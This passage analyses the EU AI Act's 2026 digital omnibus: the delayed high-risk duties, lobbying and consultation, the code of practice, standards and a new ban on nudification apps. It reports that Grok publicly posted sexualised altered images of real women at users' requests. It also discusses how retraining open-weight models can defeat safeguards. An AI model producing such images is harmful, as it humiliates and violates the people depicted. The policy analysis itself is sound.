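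The formal steps then took 81 days, almost twice as long as the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) noted when the committees voted that passing the text before 2 August was a priority for both institutions. In plenary, more than a quarter of the members who took part abstained, according to figures from European Parliament Research. Their reasons are hard to infer because a single vote covered the postponement, the machinery exemption and the new ban. The Council adopted the regulation at a meeting on employment and social policy, five days after the ambassadors cleared it, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records.

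### A start date in the Commission's hands or in the law

The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt if standards fall short) or its own guidelines. The duties would then start after six months for the listed uses and after twelve months for products. If the decision came late or not at all, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

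Parliament and the Council kept those final dates and removed the mechanism, so the duties now start on the latest dates the Commission's plan allowed. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, the Commission could have started the duties for hiring tools in mid-2027. Under the final law, those duties start in December 2027 regardless of when the standards are ready.

On protection alone, then, the Commission's plan would have been at least as good as fixed dates. The case for fixed dates rests on accountability and certainty. The draft article contained no test for when support was "adequate", and it gave neither Parliament nor the Council a veto over the decision. The Commission would also have been judging some of its own work, since its guidelines counted as support. Companies that wanted more time would have had a reason to argue privately that support was still inadequate,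 and the Commission could have given them that time by doing nothing. The final dates limited this delay to about ten months for the listed uses, assuming the Commission could have issued its decision as soon as the omnibus took effect.

Fixed dates make members of Parliament and ministers accountable for the delay, because they voted for it, and let companies plan ahead. But the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the standards are ready before the duties start. The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law, that the Commission should have the support in place in good time. They also set a few binding deadlines for guidance, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products and 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start, for guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

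Business groups preferred different approaches. SMEunited wanted to link the dates to the standards, as did telecoms associations, which asked for a full year after publication. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and named the two that ended up in the law. The Commission's proposal already included both as final dates, so the match is weak evidence that CCIA Europe's request led to their adoption.

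### The evidence behind the proposal

The European Commission justified not doing an impact assessment by arguing that the amendments only made agreed rules work more efficiently, so no policy options "could meaningfully be tested and compared". But a conditional start and a fixed start were two such options, and Parliament and the Council both chose the one the Commission had not proposed. They also disagreed with the Commission on whether companies should register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, and on how much time providers of existing generative AI should get before they must mark its output.

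In place of an assessment, the Commission published a staff working document, and it relied mainly on its own internal analysis. It estimated savings of between €297 million and €433 million. Niestadt gives the breakdown of an upper figure of €429.5 million a year:

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Later start for high-risk duties | €68 million to €204 million |
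| Extending small-firm concessions to somewhat larger companies | €2.5 million |

More than half of that total came from removing the AI literacy duty, which covers staff training. The law that passed still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so the estimate does not fit it. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission did not quantify the harm people might suffer during the extra months without high-risk duties. It expected the amendments to leave the Act's impact on fundamental rights unchanged because they did not alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. That reasoning leaves out the postponement, which delays people's protection.

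The Commission held all its consultations before it had published any text. Three consultations on other digital plans, held between April and July 2025, included questions on simplification and drew 718 responses. A four-week call for evidence on the digital package drew another 513 by mid-October, and a panel of small firms drew 106. The Commission also held what it called a large number of bilateral meetings and discussed the package with member states in June and September. Niestadt judged the consultations "quite brief".

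The Commission reported that opinion had "converged" on the need to simplify how some digital rules are applied. But opinion was split on the dates for the high-risk duties. Several business representatives asked for a new timeline, campaign groups and citizens objected to one, and small firms asked for tools and guidance more than for changes in the law.

In a joint opinion on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities opposed dropping the registration duty. Other official advice came too late to have much influence. The European Economic and Social Committee adopted its opinion the day Parliament's committees voted on theirs, and the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional government, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day of the deal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argued that the whole package should have had impact assessments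 and public consultations before the Commission proposed it. The AI negotiations were nearly over when the think tank wrote the paper, and it urged members to ask for an assessment of the data proposals instead.

### Who could read the compromise texts

The main points of both mandates were public before the trilogues began. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, had described the Council's text to subscribers even earlier, in an issue cited in its *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. Later compromises were harder to obtain. After the deal, White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) relied on official announcements because the full text was not yet available. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, compared the press releases with leaked compromise texts and explained, for example, that the new ban would also cover systems that foreseeably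 produce the banned images and have no safeguards against it.

This fits what lobbyists told Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning about the last stage of earlier negotiations, when consultancies could still follow the text but most others could not. It is only one example, though, and Taylor Wessing made its reading public.

Leaks can also mislead. The press releases did not mention AI literacy, so Taylor Wessing relied on an earlier leaked draft, in which the Commission and member states would only "encourage" companies to act. The law firm called this good news for companies, but the final law puts the duty on them.

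Official summaries were not reliable either. On the day of adoption, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated that the Commission would limit the Act's duties for products such as toys and lifts through implementing acts. The regulation instead provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, so a citizen who had only the press release would have been wrong about who controls future exemptions. The release also described the grace period for marking AI-generated content as three months, although it runs for four, from 2 August to 2 December.

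### What the technology companies had asked for

In January 2026, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying compared the whole digital package with the industry's requests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) sets the Commission's proposed wording beside passages from lobby papers, many of which companies had submitted to the Commission's own call for evidence. Three of the comparisons concern the AI Act:

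| Subject | Industry request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months after support was available; Meta wanted a pause of the whole Act | 6 or 12 months after support was available, with final dates |
| Registration | Dot Europe wanted no registration of systems that providers judge not to pose a significant risk; DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether | No registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk |
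| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council wanted to extend the permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Permission extended to other AI systems and models, under conditions |

The matches on registration and sensitive data are close, and readers can check most of them because the campaigners link to the papers. The match on dates is looser, since the industry wanted a longer delay than the Commission offered and Meta did not get its pause.

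The matching texts do not prove that industry influenced the proposal. The Commission had invited these submissions and might have reached the same view on its own, especially on the dates, where the missing standards were an obvious problem. Governments had also made some of the requests. The campaigners did not count how many industry requests the Commission had turned down or compare the proposal with what other groups had asked for, so it is impossible to say whether the industry did unusually well. By the same method, one could credit campaigners with a success in the final law, because the data protection authorities, the Economic and Social Committee and civil society groups all wanted to keep registration, and Parliament and the Council restored it in a lighter form.

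Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are open about their aims, and some of their language goes further than their evidence. They wrote that the delay would let companies release risky systems "without any safeguards", although the Act's bans and data protection law still apply. But they sometimes weighed other explanations, and concluded that insurers had probably mattered more than technology companies in the case of data protection rules on automated decisions about people.

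According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, the Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five associations to respond, but it lists no response from the three companies. Several firms and associations did reject claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but the Centre reports those rejections as answers to a February publication about a different planned law, the Digital Fairness Act. Companies often ignore such requests, so the three companies' silence is not an admission.

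The same two groups had published figures on lobbying expenditure three weeks before the proposal, based on the EU's transparency register. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, reported them:

| Year | Digital industry's annual lobbying expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2021 | €97 million |
| 2023 | €113 million |
| 2025 | €151 million |

Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. Part of the increase came from AI companies that had recently set up in Brussels, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The totals don't separate out spending on the AI Act, because they cover every EU file that concerns the industry, including the online platform laws that the US government was attacking at the time. Still, they show that the industry could afford to follow several fast-moving files at once, which few consumer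 groups can.

The campaigners also counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of Parliament's far-right groups from the 2024 elections to January 2026, compared with one in the whole previous term. The omnibus was a main topic. This is good evidence of access, but the groups had also grown in the elections, and the count does not show what any member did as a result.

### Verdicts on the result

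Parliament's two rapporteurs described the omnibus differently. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, a liberal, stressed legal certainty and said that it had preserved the Act's structure. Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Cypriot government, which had chaired the Council's negotiations, said it showed that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed".

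Many in industry thought the changes were too small. CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance complained that, apart from the postponement and the machinery exemption, the deal did little to make compliance easier. Germany's TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies, objected to the machinery exemption because it expected more bureaucracy as a result. In *Omnibus agreement*, Linklaters welcomed the delay but called the original proposals modest and found that the trilogue had watered them down. Many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that Politico interviewed also found the EU's whole simplification programme too slow, too costly and too complicated (Stan 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

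*AI Omnibus deal* (2026), by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), urged Parliament to reject the text for nearly opposite reasons. It criticised the weak evidence, the rushed timetable and the delay to accountability, and noted that companies would now enter less information in the public register. Its broadest objection was about precedent. If lawmakers can reopen a law before it applies, companies that lost the original argument can treat the waiting period as a second chance. The omnibus partly supports this worry, because the dispute that nearly sank it was about products the 2024 Act had already dealt with, not late standards. But a ban on reopening laws before they apply would have kept the August date even though the standards weren't ready.

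Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, took a position between these and considered the longer timeline reasonable. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks that the Act overregulates high-risk AI, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that Brussels had only given itself more time.

If the standards are late again, the duties for the listed uses will still begin on 2 December 2027 unless Parliament and the Council pass another amendment. If that amendment moved at the pace of the 2026 omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by about the beginning of April 2027.

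## The ban on nudification apps

The AI omnibus also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly posted the altered pictures. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked it to global outrage over these images. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

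### Eleven months from harm to rule

The Commission published its proposal in November 2025, some weeks before the outrage over Grok. By the end of March 2026, both Parliament and the Council had put a ban into their negotiating mandates. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, later said in a European Parliament press release that he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". The Council's formal text came 13 days before Parliament's, but Parliament may still have had the idea first, because its members circulate amendments well before they vote. The two versions are worded so differently that neither institution seems to have copied the other.

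Counting from early January, the negotiators took four months to agree on the ban. The formal steps took almost three more, and companies then had four months to prepare. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other rapporteur, said after the deal that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". Eleven months in total is quick for an EU law, but the four months of preparation are hard to justify for some companies. Makers of general image tools needed time to build and test filters. Apps sold for undressing people could only close, so lawmakers could have banned them as soon as the omnibus took effect in July.

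How long the rule took also depends on when the harm began. Nudification apps existed long before Grok, and the Commission's first yearly check of the bans drew on incidents from January 2024 onwards. Its public consultation on that check ended in July 2025, four months before it proposed the omnibus without any new ban. Counting from the end of that consultation, the rule took about sixteen months. The Commission published its finding that the bans had a potential gap on 20 May 2026, thirteen days after the negotiators had agreed to fill it.

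### Why the Act's quicker routes could not do it

Only a new law can change the list of banned practices, so a delegated act could not add the ban. The yearly review could not add it either, because it leads at most to a proposal.

Other parts of the Act did not help much either. The Commission can add high-risk uses only in certain areas, and making pictures is not one of them. The strictest duties for general-purpose models probably do not cover fake nudes made with ordinary image models. The duty to mark AI-generated content helps people recognise a picture as fake, but a marked picture can still humiliate the person in it.

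The remaining option was a new law, and the omnibus was already under negotiation. Dionigi and Koop found that trilogue files completed within one term took 529 days on average. At that pace, if the Commission had proposed a separate law in mid-January 2026, the institutions would have signed it at the end of June 2027. They signed the omnibus on 8 July 2026, so adding the ban to it plausibly saved about a year.

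The ban did not fit the omnibus's purpose of making the Act simpler to apply. The law's recitals, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces, justify it partly as a way to clarify companies' obligations and so address "implementation challenges". This justification is weak, since the Act had no such ban to clarify. The recitals are more convincing when they focus on the harm itself, describing non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and referring to abuse "at scale".

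### What existing law already covered

Sharing sexual deepfakes is already a crime in many countries. Bailie (2026) found in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that a smaller but growing number of jurisdictions also punish making or requesting them. South Korea has one of the most comprehensive laws, with up to seven years in prison for making such an image and up to three for possessing or watching one. In England and Wales, a 2025 law made it an offence to intentionally create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. In the EU, a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and publishing such images by June 2027.

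Two EU laws also apply to companies. An altered photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so data protection law governs what a company does with it. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, and the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. While the ban was under negotiation, the Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and Ireland's data protection authority opened its own in February.

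The EU therefore had some ways to act against Grok without the ban. It had fewer ways to act against a small app that makes a picture for one customer, because the picture may never appear on a platform. Criminal law mainly applies to the person who made or shared the image, usually after the harm is done, and often does not cover the company that sold the tool. The United Kingdom has also treated the tools as a separate problem, and in October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences that cover them.

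The ban does not replace the older laws, which a victim still needs to get a picture removed. For this reason Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, reads the ban alongside the Digital Services Act's rules on reporting and remedies. The older law comes first even in a case like Grok's, where the AI system is part of a very large platform. The omnibus puts the Commission in charge of such systems, and the Commission starts from the risk assessment that the platform has to make under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can still enforce the ban afterwards.

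### How the wording changed in the negotiations

The new text bans systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. It makes an exception for material made with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate point bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

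The wording developed quickly, and the four-column document shows how. The version from the Council of the European Union and the other institutions dated 8 May, the day after the deal, is 228 pages long. The Commission's column has no ban, and the other three differ:

| | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Images and videos | Images, videos, audio and similar material | As in the Council's mandate |
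| Child sexual abuse material | No separate ban | Separate ban | Separate ban |
| Safeguards that protect a company | "Effective" | "Effective" | "Reasonable and adequate" |
| Correcting misuse | Continuous prevention of misuse | "Reliably correct" any misuse that is observed or reported | "Correct" observed or reported misuse |
| Users | Exempt if effective safeguards are in place | No separate test | In breach only if they use the system to make the banned material |

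Companies gained from the weaker standard for safeguards, and the document gives no reason for the change. But the agreed text also requires them to take foreseeable misuse into account, which neither mandate stated in those words. The Council had banned systems "capable of" producing the material, and the final law drops that phrase. The Council had defined "capable" by almost the same conditions that the final law applies to companies, so the change is smaller than it appears.

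Read literally, the Council's mandate banned any use of a system with poor safeguards, so a designer who used one to make a landscape image would have broken the law. The negotiators fixed this by limiting the ban to people who use a system to make the banned material, which is evidence that private bargaining can improve a text as well as weaken it.

The Bavarian business association vbw has a copy of the document on its website. Other outside groups may have had it too, but the copy there fits the pattern in earlier trilogues, where compromise texts spread through contacts.

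### Three examples

The Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the ban is narrower for deployers and does not cover images they make by accident.

**An app sold for undressing people.** The app's intended purpose is to make the banned images, so its provider breaks the law by offering it in the EU. If the provider claims that the app only serves people who want pictures of themselves, then under the recitals it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A tick box would hardly be enough, because the user may not be the person in the picture.

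The fine may not deter a small provider. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, however, the lower figure applies, so an app maker with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. Authorities would also have to find the company, which may be anonymous and based outside the EU.

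A person who uses a nudification app might not be breaking the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager uses the app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate, only other laws apply, such as criminal law.

The ban applies to a general image tool that isn't intended to produce these images only if two conditions are met. The images must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

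It is unclear how effective these measures have to be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, but the recitals accept measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If a filter stopped 99.9% of a million attempts, a thousand images would still get through. A regulator could call the filter reliable because its failure rate is low, or unreliable because a thousand people might be harmed.

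Grok's pictures came from ordinary requests, so they were foreseeable and reproducible, and a similar case would depend largely on the filters xAI had in place. But many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, and the recitals exclude realistic, partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activities. The ban would not have covered a good part of the episode that led to it. A wider ban would have been harder to define, and the recitals mention virtual clothes-fitting apps as an example of the legitimate tools lawmakers wanted to protect.

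Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. Suppose a developer releases one with good safeguards and a user retrains it on explicit images until the safeguards stop working. The developer has a good defence if this counts as "significant technical modification", but the Act does not define the phrase. Days of retraining probably count. It is much less clear whether loading a small add-on made by someone else would count, although the result could be the same.

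Under the recitals, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on whether a model was released as open source. A developer that runs its own website can change a filter quickly, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers may also argue that the ban does not cover them, because it applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model on its own as only a component of a system. A user who alters the model and publishes a working version made for the banned purpose becomes a provider and has no such defence.

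To check a system's safeguards against producing child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to try to make the system produce it. The recitals accept such tests where national law provides a defence, so a developer may be able to run them lawfully in one member state but not in another.

### Guidance after the start date

The Commission could settle some of these questions in its guidelines, but it opened a consultation on a draft only when the ban began. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies will have to follow the ban for at least five weeks without final guidance. The Commission also published its guidelines on the Act's original bans two days after those bans started in February 2025. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can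 interpret the bans authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*.

In the same law, lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, partly because guidance was missing, but went ahead with the ban without guidance. The difference is defensible for apps made to undress people, whose providers need no guidance to know what they are selling. It is less defensible for a small company with a general image tool, which faces the uncertainty about safeguards that led lawmakers to give high-risk providers more time.

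### Wide support and no impact assessment

The harm was not in dispute and both institutions wanted a ban, so an impact assessment would probably not have changed that decision. It would have been more useful for the duty on general image tools, which affects many companies that never intended to make sexual images. It could have compared filters and their failure rates, estimated the cost for small developers and asked whether users would move to altered models on their own computers. It could also have counted how many of Grok's pictures the proposed definition covered.

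The Commission's proposal did not include the ban, so the accompanying staff document could not have assessed it. The recitals argue that the ban is a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and requires only reasonable safeguards. The argument is sensible, but it contains no figures that a critic could check. Parliament and the Council had almost four months between the outrage and the deal, which was enough time to publish at least a short study of the safeguards.

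The ban also changed how the omnibus looked. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the deal as simpler rules for business and a ban to protect citizens. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) similarly described up to 16 extra months for industry and a ban "with teeth" for victims. In the final vote, members of Parliament could not reject the postponement without also rejecting the ban.

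This may help to explain why far more members abstained than voted against. But the postponement did not depend on the abstentions, because the omnibus would still have passed by 423 votes to 231 if every member who abstained had voted against it. To defeat it, at least 97 of its supporters would also have had to change sides, and the late standards and the approaching August deadline gave them reasons to vote for it with or without a ban. The ban may have muted public criticism of the delay, but the vote count does not measure that.

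The ban probably gained more from being in the omnibus than the postponement gained from having the ban alongside it. The omnibus was already under negotiation and had a deadline that neither institution wanted to miss. But being in the omnibus also put the ban at risk, because the April trilogue broke down over AI in products, a dispute that had nothing to do with nudification but could have blocked the ban too.

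## The code of practice and the technical standards

Only a new law could ban nudification apps, but much of the AI Act can change without one. The Commission can amend certain lists and numbers by delegated act. Companies also rely on a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models and on technical standards for high-risk systems, neither of which Parliament or the Council votes on. These documents are not always faster to produce than a law. Independent experts wrote the code in about ten months, but the first AI standard took more than three years, roughly as long as the Act.

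### What the Commission can amend

The Commission may use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, the conditions under which a listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties, the documents companies must keep, and the threshold and criteria for deciding which models carry systemic risk. The AI omnibus added the power to limit the Act's duties for AI in some products.

The EU treaties let lawmakers give the Commission such powers only over the non-essential parts of a law, and lawmakers must define each power's purpose, scope and duration. Before it adds a high-risk use, the Commission must consider how widely people already use the system, whether it has caused harm, how much people depend on its results and how easily they can reverse those results. A new use must also fall within one of the existing areas, such as education, so the Commission could add another kind of exam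 software but probably not companion chatbots as a group.

A proposed law fails if lawmakers do nothing, but a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council vetoes it. They have at least three months to do so and cannot amend the act. A veto in Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members, currently 361 votes. A veto in the Council needs 72% of the member states (20 of the 27) representing 65% of the EU's population. In June 2026, 654 members of Parliament took part in the final vote on the omnibus. At that turnout, opponents of a delegated act would need the votes of 55% of those taking part, and every abstention would help the Commission.

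That default suits a number like the computing threshold, which becomes outdated whatever lawmakers think of it, better than it suits a decision to remove protection. If the Commission took a use off the high-risk list, the people affected would have three months to find out and persuade 361 members of the European Parliament to object.

### A code written by independent experts

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had been ready by that August, the Commission could have set common rules itself by implementing act.

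The European Commission held a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Its AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts to chair the work and write the text. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They worked in four groups from September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

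The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers and a chapter on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways would have.

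The Commission published the full list of signatories in August 2025, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

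### Unequal access to the drafting

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs disclosed that the next version would draw on a survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. There is a reasonable case for the workshops, because developers know how they test their models and which measures would be impractical, but they also had a financial interest in a weaker code.

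Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used interviews and lobby papers to investigate how the code was drafted. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The draft was public, but other participants could not answer Meta's arguments because its paper was confidential.

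Companies could also go to the Commission directly. In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The code was a frequent topic, but the figures do not count those meetings separately. In June, the two campaign groups complained to the Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest in the making of the code and said that the Commission had not responded to them (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

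Access seems to have become less equal near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access at that stage. Theirs is an opinion article, but it fits what Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning found about the last weeks of trilogues. According to Andrews, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, also thought developers had won important concessions in the final code.

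None of this shows which company obtained which change, or why Meta, one of the code's strongest critics, still refused to sign. Because the code is voluntary, a company can press for weaker wording and then refuse to sign, while the weaker wording remains for everyone else.

### Published drafts and trilogue texts

Anyone could read and compare three full drafts of the code, whereas outsiders to a trilogue normally have to wait for the final text or obtain a leak. The treatment of fundamental rights is the best example of what this access made possible.

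The AI Act mentions discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that general-purpose models can pose. In the third draft, the chairs moved such risks to a list that developers did not have to consider. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a response from a digital rights group, traced the change to a narrow reading of the Act under which a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced capabilities cause it. That reading is possible because negotiators left the word "specific" ambiguous in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The drafters instead argued that developers cannot know about every product built on their models, so the companies that build those products should answer for violations of rights.

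The final text changed again, in what the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes as an attempt to "split the difference". Fundamental rights are still missing from the list of risks that every developer of a powerful model must assess, but developers must also draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, using a broad set of factors. Critics did not get the old wording back, and they may not have caused the partial change. But because the draft was published, they could object to a specific provision four months before the code was final, which the public could rarely do with the fourth column of a trilogue table.

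In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs also asked participants for written comments by 30 March, less than three weeks after publication, and said they needed more time for consultation and discussion. They published no further full draft before July, so for those four months the code was about as hard to follow as a trilogue.

The text has not changed since then, but more interpretation has built up around it. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible gaps between the code and the Commission's guidelines, and asked why the Commission had or had not decided to give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by implementing act (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). The inquiry also covered reporting on energy consumption. In October she closed an inquiry into energy reporting,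 apparently the same one, and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

The same month, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a single commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a court would interpret a statute, and ends with a checklist. A checklist is useful to a compliance team, but it also adds another document between the Act that Parliament adopted and what companies do, and nobody consulted the code's thousand participants about it as the chairs had on the drafts.

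That last point is an inference from the study's stated method of legal analysis and comparison with other safety-critical industries. The study is also only advice, so companies can depart from it.

### Who writes the standards

Unlike the code, harmonised standards give the companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the AI standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The committee opens each draft to a public enquiry, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks it against the law. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

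Some of the choices in technical standards are political. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements. A hiring tool that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It would pass a test that compares the two groups' error rates but fail one that compares their selection rates. Napolitano (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft standard on bias, which opened for comment in October 2026, will help determine what counts as fair under the Act. The European Ombudsman made a similar point in September 2025, when she opened an inquiry and described the choices in AI standards as partly discretionary and not only technical.

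The evidence about who makes these choices is contradictory. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% (about 13 people) from civil society. The European Commission (2025) replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, but acknowledged that industry was in the majority. In February 2026 the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

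The questionnaire is hard to rely on. The Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list does not give the experts' employers, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory's count covers only the people it could identify, so it may overstate industry's share.

Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the work. The Commission gives these four organisations about €4.2 million a year for their standards work across all industries, which is less than half of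 what Meta spends on EU lobbying.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. It had to revise the request in 2025 to match the final law. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, so the committee could not simply adopt it. The standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways.

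In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to work faster but argued that it could not interfere with the technical content, because standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity. It could have written "common specifications" itself to replace the standards, but it was not planning to and considered issuing guidance instead.

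According to Napolitano, the first AI Act standard, on quality management, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It came from the working group led by Small Business Standards, so the delay can't simply be blamed on groups with less money. The published documents also don't show that large companies slowed the work to postpone their duties.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. More than three months later, the Commission answered that it did not have them. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, but the documents stay on the standards bodies' platform. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what. The trade unions' public newsletter on the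 work must respect the same confidentiality about ongoing projects (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

The group then complained to the Ombudsman, citing two judgments of the Court of Justice. In 2016, in a dispute over stone supplied to an Irish builder, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified releasing finished standards to two non-profit groups. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the 2024 judgment did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho,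 noted that the Court had not decided that question.

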